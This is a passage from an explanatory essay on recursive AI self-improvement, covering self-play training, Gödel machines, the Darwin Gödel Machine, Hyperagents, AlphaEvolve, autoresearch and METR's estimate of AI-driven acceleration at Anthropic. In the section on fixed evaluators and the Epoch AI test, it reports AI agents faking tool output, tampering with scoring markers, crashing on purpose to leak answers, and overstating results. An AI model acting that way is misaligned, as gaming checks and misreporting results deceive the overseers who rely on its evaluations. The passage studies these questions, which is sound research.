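These models came from the Qwen2.5 family, which the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained on about 18 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The "Zero" in the system's name means that people supplied no example problems for the additional training. The models could already read, write code and solve many problems before self-play began, whereas AlphaZero's network started out unable to play chess at all. Absolute Zero is therefore evidence that a capable model can improve itself with an exact checker,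 but not that a simple program could become a capable model in the same way.

Chengsong Huang and colleagues designed R-Zero, published in August 2025, to work without such a checker. It makes two copies of a language model, one to set problems and the other to solve them. The problem-setter gets the highest reward when the solver has about an even chance of success. The solver answers each problem several times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. A model with 4 billion parameters gained about 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning.

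The weakness is that the most common answer may be wrong. As the problems became harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, so the solver was increasingly trained on its own wrong answers. AlphaZero avoided this problem even when it played terribly, because checkmate wins the game however weak the players are, so it still learned from correct results.

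In work on language models through 2026, self-improvement has also been strongest when a formal checker could verify the result, and weakest when a model judged its own work without outside evidence. Without that evidence, training can reinforce mistakes or make the model's answers less varied.

Even an exact checker doesn't show which problems are worth solving. AlphaZero never had to choose a problem, because its only task was to win the game it was playing. A program designed to improve AI would have to choose which improvements to look for, and a bad choice might become clear only after an expensive training run.

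## AI agents that rewrite their own code

Eurisko could edit its own control procedure, but its edits always introduced bugs. A program that rewrites itself needs to tell a good change from a bad one before the change does lasting damage. It could require a mathematical proof that the change will help, or try the change and measure the result.

### Waiting for a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, took the stricter approach. A Gödel machine (named after the logician Kurt Gödel) may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works as follows:

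1. Programmers supply an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs.
2. They also supply axioms describing the hardware, the starting code, whatever they know about the environment, and a utility function, which measures the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
3. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making it now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone.
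4. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

In step 3, the proof has to show that making the change now is better than waiting, because leaving the code alone includes the option of searching longer and finding a better rewrite later. The machine therefore never accepts a small improvement that would be expected to block a larger one.

The drawback is that the machine must ignore any rewrite it can't prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine could never make some useful rewrites, even with unlimited computing power. A real machine would also miss rewrites whose proofs need more time or memory than it has.

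The practical difficulty is worse, because nobody has axioms from which to prove whether a change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a program that writes code with the help of a language model. Whether the tool helps depends on how the model was trained and what tasks it gets, and a tool that suits one setup may hinder the model in another.

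### Testing changes instead

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with tests of each new version on programming tasks. It improves a coding agent, which is a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its weights stayed frozen. The agent could rewrite only its harness, which is the Python code that gives the model its instructions and tools and sets the order of its steps.

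The first agent had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite a file only as a whole. The loop then ran like this:

1. An archive holds the first agent and all its working descendants. The system picks parents from it at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads a parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement.
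3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough it attempts 50 more, and the strongest candidates go on to a total of 200. (The second benchmark stopped at 50.)
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of choosing a parent is proportional to

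w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is its number of working children. A childless agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. After nine working children, the better agent's weight falls to 0.05 and the two are almost equally likely. Weak agents stay available because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. The best agent's own line of descent included two such dips.

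### What 80 new agents achieved

After 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. The most useful changes were fairly mundane. They let the editing tool show selected lines and replace a single piece of text, and had the agent make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best.

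These gains are real, but a loop that tests many changes will also keep some that scored well by luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that if a loop tests 99 changes that make no difference, and the scores have independent random errors, it will still accept about four of them. Its score will appear to rise by 2.5 standard deviations of those errors. On a test of 50 tasks with a true success rate of 14%, that would be about 12 percentage points. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during its search and 16.5 on the full benchmark, and luck probably explains part of the difference.

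Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the loop removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, always continues from the latest agent | 23% | 14% |
| Always continues from the best agent | 39.7% | 30% |

In the third row, the agents being improved never make the changes themselves. That version still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, so most of the gain did not need recursive self-improvement. Letting better agents make the changes added the other 11 points. The archive mattered even more. People designed both the archive and the rule for picking parents, and the agents could not edit either.

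Even the 11 points may be partly due to higher spending. The full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. Random variation between runs is a less likely explanation, at least on Polyglot, where three full runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

These results are some evidence that k in the growth equation is above 0, since better agents seem to have been better at making improvements, but they are no evidence that k is above 1. Gains tapered off quickly when the first agent made all the changes. The full system kept improving for longer, but 80 iterations are too few to tell where it would have stopped.

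### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming tasks also gets better at improving itself. Schmidhuber and his colleagues questioned this in late 2025 with the Huxley-Gödel Machine. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, since an agent with a good score may still produce poor successors.

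Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, went further and let the system rewrite the procedure that decides what to change. They also tried it outside programming:

| Task | First agent | Best evolved agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (full Polyglot) | 8.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0% | 71% | 63% for a hand-built agent |
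| Designing rewards to train a simulated robot (score) | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.35 for a standard reward |

The extra freedom brought no clear advantage on coding. On the other two tasks, the new system easily beat the original Darwin Gödel Machine, but its lead over a version that people had adapted to those tasks was small enough that it could be due to chance. Some of its inventions, such as a record of which changes had worked and a memory of lessons from earlier attempts, would be useful in almost any project.

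The team tested whether the improver itself had got better by taking improvers that had evolved on the last two tasks and giving them a new one, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Starting from the same simple agent, an evolved improver typically raised accuracy from 0% to 62% in 50 iterations, while the original improver typically produced no improvement. This is the study's most direct evidence of recursion. But the simple agent scored 0% because its answers were in the wrong format. The model inside it could presumably grade some solutions correctly from the start, so much of the gain may have come from fixing the format.

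The advantage also shrank with time. After 200 iterations in which the improvers could keep changing, runs that started with an evolved agent reached 64% and runs that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could again be due to chance. The team says its results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

Tests that isolate the improver are rare. Chen, Zhu and Zheng audited 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claim a better improver, but only four of those 26 compare an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point on the same budget. In one of the four, which tested a system called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, a clear gain from one round of improving the improver. To show that such gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the comparison over many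 rounds and find that the advantage grows.

### AlphaEvolve and autoresearch

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025, improves other programs rather than its own code. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it, the system keeps a population of candidate programs, and language models change some of the better ones. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results to determine which programs survive.

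People therefore choose the problem and the measure of success, and usually write the first program. Choosing well can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting their instructions until the system produced valid solutions.

AlphaEvolve is relevant to the seed hypothesis because some of its discoveries are used to develop AI. They include better scheduling for Google's data centres, simpler circuits for its AI chips, and faster code for multiplying matrices, which is most of the computation in training a language model. Google DeepMind reported that one of these changes made an important piece of code 23% faster and cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so it helped to speed up the training of the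 kind of model it uses, but only slightly. Ten successive 1% reductions would cut training time by less than 10%, and each would probably be harder to find than the last, because matrix multiplication can't run faster than the chips allow.

In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler loop called autoresearch. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a coding agent changes the script that trains a small language model, then trains the model for five minutes. If one measure of the model's accuracy improves, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it restores the old script. It can run about 100 experiments a night on a single graphics processor.

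Karpathy's agent ran roughly 700 experiments and kept 20 changes. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, by 11%. The changes were found on a small model but also worked on one twice as deep. The average reduction was about 0.6% per change, and the agent tried about 35 ideas for each one it kept. It was training a different and far weaker model than the one it ran on, so none of these gains made the agent itself any better at research.

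| System | What it improved | What stayed fixed | Who chose the measure | Did gains slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own harness | Language model, archive rules, tests | Researchers | Unclear after 80 iterations |
| Hyperagents | Its harness and its method of improvement | Language model, tests, usually the choice of parents | Researchers | The head start had mostly gone by 200 iterations |
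| AlphaEvolve | Programs, including some used to train AI | Its own design, the evaluator | The user | Unknown across generations of Gemini |
| Autoresearch | A small model's training script | The agent, the five-minute limit, the measure | Karpathy | Unknown, with 1 change in 35 kept |

### Bounded and open-ended improvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all study bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. The survey distinguishes this from open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or process of improvement and has nothing fixed outside the loop to constrain it.

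By this definition, all four systems in the table are bounded. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers call its search "open-ended", but they mean that it keeps many agents as possible starting points. *Hyperagents* comes closest to being unbounded because it can edit its method of improvement, but not its tests. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from 2026, changes its evaluators as its agents improve, but it checks each new evaluator against objective results or human labels that stay the same.

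Researchers have good reason to keep the evaluator fixed. Eurisko had a rule that raised its own score by claiming credit for other rules' discoveries, and modern agents find similar tricks. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes faked the output of its tools and tampered with the markers used to score it. In a benchmark called the Meta-Agent Challenge, one agent had to build a program for a task it couldn't solve honestly, so it built one that crashed on purpose and revealed the answers in the error messages.

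A fixed evaluator also limits how far a loop can go, because an agent that gets full marks has nothing left to learn from the test. Somebody then has to write a harder one. A-Evolve-Training, an autonomous system, offers a hint that AI might take over some of this work. According to the survey, the system spent several weeks adjusting the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model without human involvement. Partway through, it detected that its internal test scores were rising but its scores on an outside measure were not, and it began to count suspiciously high internal scores against a candidate. It finished eighth of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. But it could detect the problem only because people had provided the outside measure.

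### Whether any of these is a simple seed

The Darwin Gödel Machine started with simple code, consisting of two tools and short instructions that a programmer could have written in a day or so. This code could do nothing without its language model, which had already learned to program from an enormous amount of human writing.

The team's own tests on Polyglot give an idea of how much the model matters. The machine had evolved its harness there with OpenAI's o3-mini doing the tasks:

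| Model doing the tasks | First harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first harness helped slightly more than the whole self-improvement process. With either Claude model, the evolved harness added only about one point. It seems to have made up mainly for difficulties that o3-mini had and the Claude models did not. On SWE-bench, the benefit carried over better to a newer model. A harness that had evolved there with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5%, so a good harness can remain useful when a better model arrives.

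A system that can improve only its harness will probably stop making large gains once the harness no longer limits the model's performance. To go much further, it would have to improve the model. Zhang and colleagues designed their method with this in mind, but left it for later because training a language model takes so much computing power. Training the model would also slow the loop, because every new version would need its own training run.

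These systems are also poor candidates for a local takeoff. The Darwin Gödel Machine's code is public, and a harness is easy to copy and often works with other companies' models. Rivals can't easily copy the trained model, which belongs to one of the few companies that can afford to train one.

Researchers disagree about how soon the remaining human work will disappear. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), the computer scientist Zitong Yang says people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. Jeff Clune, who helped to create the Darwin Gödel Machine, thinks solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining. He gives self-improving AI a 10% chance of arriving within two years and 50% within five. Clune knows the technology well, but he also co-founded a company that has raised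 more than $650 million to build it.

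## AI speeding up AI research in 2026

The self-rewriting agents changed only the code around a language model, not the model's weights. AI companies run a larger loop when they use their models to help train better ones. The most detailed public evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR concluded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that help from AI was probably the main reason.

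### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It also saw test scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's performance, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It didn't try the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

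METR took the period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. It produced several estimates of how much faster progress has been since then:

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgment | About 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | All the evidence, public and redacted |
| Benchmark index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in scores after October 2025 compared with growth before |
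| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different choices of data and method |
| Benchmark index, all developers' models | 1.4 | As in the second row, with other companies' models included |

All of these involve well-specified tasks, with clear instructions and an answer that someone can check. METR is uncertain how closely results on such tasks reflect real-world ability.

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses and is funded by donations, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic did, however, give METR free use of its models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

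### How the benchmark figure works

The figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The unofficial guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

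The index uses item response theory, a method for comparing people who have sat different exams. In its usual form, the share of a benchmark that a model gets right is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the results together, so no model has to take every test. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model 4 points above the difficulty scores 98.2%, and one 6 points above scores 99.8%. Once models are this far ahead of a benchmark, a large difference in capability makes almost no difference to the score. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way, which makes the newest models the hardest to place.

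Anthropic tests for acceleration by fitting a two-piece line to the scores over time and comparing the slopes. METR estimates that the slope after October 2025 was 1.9 times the slope before, so the models gained nearly as much in one year as they previously would have in two. But a two-piece line assumes that the pace changed once and then stayed constant, so it can show that progress sped up but not that it was still speeding up a year later. It therefore can't be used to estimate k in the growth equation.

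The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz points out that including the unreleased models raises it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. They also make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump when it introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, in 2026 and otherwise progressed at its old rate. The public models alone leave room for that argument, and a single jump would be a much weaker sign of a feedback loop than a lasting increase in speed. A LessWrong user redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well, which would still be an acceleration, though a smaller one.

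METR gets a figure of 1.4 rather than 1.9 when it includes other developers' models, and it offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look steeper than it was and mean that 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make 1.4 the less reliable figure.

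### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as it used to, it would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025.

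It rules out training compute as a cause of the acceleration with more confidence, because compute did not grow faster than before. Lorica (2026) also stresses this in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has since made a consistent claim in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that better algorithms, rather than more compute, have produced most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

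But people can improve algorithms without AI's help, and one such improvement could explain much of the change. The blogger nostalgebraist made this case in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's report came out. OpenAI's scores on the public index started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody attributed that change to AI doing research, because AI agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores also started to rise about twice as fast, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the full benefit of the same training method a year or so later.

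This is a serious objection. It explains the size of Anthropic's acceleration, and also why it lasted, since OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster rate after 2024. METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025 concedes part of it. The public scores can't settle how much AI is contributing now, and METR's reasons for its 80% are among the things Anthropic redacted, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.)

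### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a list of what was missing, which includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

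Anthropic explained the redactions in a December letter to the chair of a British parliamentary committee. White (2026), who heads the company's operations in the UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and said the company broadly agreed with the conclusions.

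Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment, though in one case they can compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just under 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to 2.

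The distinction mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic had published its own compute figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but this assessment did not independently verify them.

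### Eight times as much code

Before METR's assessment, the most widely quoted evidence was about how much code AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

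Research did not go eight times as fast. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, as HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out by how much. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers had spent about half their time coding, and that AI helped with nothing else. A standard economic formula for combining two kinds of work then gives

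research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

Eight times as much code multiplies each researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Extra code helps less and less if researchers don't have more time to choose experiments and think about the results.

The formula assumes that code can partly replace other work, for example when a researcher runs twenty experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. If every project instead needed fixed amounts of coding and other work, a project with 8 days of each would take 9 days instead of 16 once coding was eight times as fast. Researchers would then finish about 1.8 times as many projects and write only 1.8 times as much code. They actually wrote eight times as much, so they must have found uses for code that they would not have bothered to write by hand.

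Kwa found that the estimated rise in researchers' total output hardly changes across a wide range of assumptions about how well code replaces other work. If code is a fairly poor replacement, researchers must be coding about 23 times as fast but spending only 17% of their time on it. If it is a good one, they must be coding about five times as fast and spending 83% of their time on it. Total output rises by a factor of 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second.

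The quality of the code matters more. In a METR trial in early 2025, open-source developers wrote more lines per task when they could use AI, probably 1.2 to 2.6 times as many. AI may also help most with code of little value, such as a web page showing how a project's tasks depend on one another.

Progress depends on compute as well as on researchers, because they have to test their ideas. Kwa cites a suggestion from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. Applying the first exponent to Kwa's estimates shows how much of the eightfold increase might remain:

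| Assumption about the code | Output per researcher | Pace of research, with compute unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI speeds up unimportant code more | 2.3 to 2.7 times | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| The same, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines | 1.8 to 2.1 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |

These results rest on guesses about exponents, and Kwa says that some colleagues at METR disagree. The results could also be too low, because if AI made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, output per researcher in the first row would rise to 3.2 times its old level. Still, the table shows how an enormous increase in code can be consistent with a modest increase in progress.

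The code figures can also help test whether AI caused the acceleration. Output per person was about 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. The method in the first row implies that the pace of research rose from about 1.3 to 1.8 times the old rate over that half-year. If AI was the main cause, Anthropic's scores should therefore curve upwards, perhaps after a delay, whereas if the main cause was a new training method, they should bend once and then follow a straight line. A few noisy data points from a single year aren't enough to tell these patterns apart yet.

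### What researchers feel and what a doubling requires

Anthropic's staff report larger gains than the table implies. In March 2026 the company polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that output was about four times as high with AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that AI was as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

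There are good reasons to discount such reports. In METR's early trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, partly because they had little experience with it. People also tend to notice speed more than value. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

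Yet Cotra argues that if progress really has doubled, the speed-up for researchers must be very large:

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on the quality of its algorithms. Researchers speed up only the algorithms, so these have to improve by more than twice the old rate to double the total, perhaps two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't grow faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
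3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, researchers might need to work about ten times as fast just to maintain the doubled pace.

Cotra notes that this agrees with informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly twelvefold gain. It doesn't agree with Kwa's estimate of about 2.5. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Kwa used figures from the spring and Anthropic had stronger models by October. But the gap also depends heavily on which of METR's estimates is right. If algorithms supplied 60% of the earlier growth and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, Cotra's first two steps imply that a total speed-up of 1.9 requires researchers to be almost five times as fast. A speed-up of 1.4 requires them to be only about 2.4 times as fast. The code figures therefore fit more easily with the lower end of METR's range, unless AI helps a great deal with work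 other than coding.

### Two tests that AI failed

AI did badly in two 2026 studies that tested whether it could make discoveries without a company's staff directing it. It should be able to do this if it is already a good researcher in its own right.

Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

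*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. This is a more realistic test than a benchmark, because nobody could have trained the agents on the answers and experts judged the work as research. But two questions are too few to establish how often agents would fail.

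### How both findings can be true

METR assessed how fast a company progresses when its researchers use AI, whereas Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested what AI achieves when it must also supply the research judgment. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight for engineering and two for choosing the question and judging the results. If AI does the engineering ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 weeks, and the researcher can finish more than three times as many projects in the same time. The same AI might produce nothing useful alone if it chooses poor questions or misjudges the results.

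In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI was mostly speeding up engineering work rather than research judgment. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human direction, although researchers saw "signs of life". Kirgis and colleagues' agents likewise could do the engineering but could not produce a result that the experts accepted.

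People also protect a company from AI's mistakes. When a model overstates its findings, as both models did in Epoch AI's test, a researcher can repeat the experiment and discard the result if it doesn't replicate. Only about one in 35 ideas from Karpathy's autoresearch agent was useful, but the agent was still worth running because a five-minute test could identify the good ones. An AI that built on its own bad results would waste later experiments.

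AI can also speed up progress without inventing a major new method. Autoresearch kept changes that cut training time by an average of about 0.6% each. A hundred changes of that size would cut it by about 45%, if a team could find that many and they all worked together. Agents could help a great deal with this kind of work and still fail Epoch AI's test, which required a single large improvement.

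The choice of tasks may also exaggerate the contrast. Benchmarks with clear answers suit AI, and an answer that passes isn't always useful. One of METR's *Notes* from March 2026 reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a version of SWE-bench. Anthropic's models could therefore be improving twice as fast on the index but more slowly at research. If so, the loop would be weaker than the figure of 1.9 implies, because only gains in research ability help build the next model.

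The current arrangement resembles the third of Yudkowsky's four stages, in which a seed AI does a significant share of the work but progress still depends on its programmers' creativity. This is enough for a feedback loop, since a better model helps researchers build the next one sooner. But as long as people supply the judgment, they limit the gain. In the ten-week example, even infinitely fast engineering would leave two weeks of human work, so research could never go more than five times as fast. Whether the loop could keep accelerating without more people or compute depends on how soon AI can do that remaining work.

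### How large the start was

Anthropic's loop began with far more than a few programmers and a computer. The company had enough research staff to poll 130 of them, and by November 2026 it was preparing for a stock market flotation that Chan and Huamani say may be the largest ever. It had spent four years building models before code output per engineer began to rise, and its models were already among the best in the world when they started to make much difference to the work.

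The compute was also enormous, although smaller than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A modern AI chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need about 3,200 years to do 10^26. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. With Greenblatt's exponents, that growth would multiply the effective research input by about 1.6 each year, even without any help from AI.

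Claude learned to write code from a vast amount of human-written text and code. The Qwen2.5 models in the self-play experiments were trained on about 18 trillion tokens before self-play began, and a leading model probably didn't need much less. People also wrote the codebase that Claude now extends and many of the tests that measure its progress.

The lead has not been secure either. In nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI pulled ahead after its speed-up in 2024, and Anthropic overtook it after its own speed-up a year later. The redactions suggest that Anthropic expects its methods to be useful to competitors if they leak. Britain banned the export of textile machines in the eighteenth century for similar reasons, but an AI company has more to fear from a leak because a rival can try out a training method without first recruiting a skilled mechanic to build a machine.

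## When the feedback loop would sustain itself

If Anthropic's models are now improving twice as fast as before, they might continue at the new pace, or the pace might keep rising. In September 2026, Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues tried to work out what separates these two cases. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Speeding up only by hiring more people or buying more chips doesn't count.

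They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a company can train an equally good model with a third of the compute, or a better model with the same compute.

### Three responses in a loop

An improvement in algorithms feeds back in three steps:

1. Better algorithms produce a more able model from the same training compute.
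2. The more able model adds to research effort, which combines the work of people, AI researchers and experiments.
3. The extra effort finds more improvements in algorithms, though these usually get harder to find.

The loop sustains itself if the responses at the three steps, multiplied together, exceed one. Let v be the percentage rise in ability when algorithms become 1% more efficient, and let u be the percentage rise in research effort when ability rises by 1%. The returns to research, r, measure how much further algorithms can advance, for each 1% of extra effort, before progress slows to its old percentage rate. The condition is then

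r × u × v > 1

To see where it comes from, let A be algorithmic efficiency and R research effort, and suppose that dA/dt is proportional to

R^λ·A^φ

Here λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and φ measures how past progress affects it. If φ is below 1, a fixed amount of effort improves algorithms by a smaller percentage each year. When algorithms become 1% more efficient, research effort rises by uv%, so dA/dt rises by φ + λuv per cent. This sum is k in the growth equation, and growth accelerates if it exceeds 1. Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives

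λ/(1 − φ) × u × v > 1

and λ/(1 − φ) is r.

The numbers in the next table are illustrations, not estimates. The two companies differ only in how much a more capable model helps with research.

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r (λ = 0.6, φ = 0.5) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Response of research effort to ability, u | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Response of ability to efficiency, v | 2 | 2 |
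| Product of the three | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| k in the growth equation | 1.1 | 0.86 |
| Successive doubling times of efficiency, in months | 6, 5.6, 5.2, 4.9 … | 6, 6.6, 7.3, 8.0 … |
| Time for ten doublings | 45 months | 97 months |

In the company above the threshold, a 1% gain in efficiency brings 2% more ability and 1% more research effort. The extra effort is enough to maintain the old percentage growth rate until efficiency has risen by 1.2%. It has risen by only 1%, so growth speeds up. In the other company, the extra effort from a 1% gain can maintain the old rate only until efficiency has risen by 0.72%, so growth slows down even though AI is helping.

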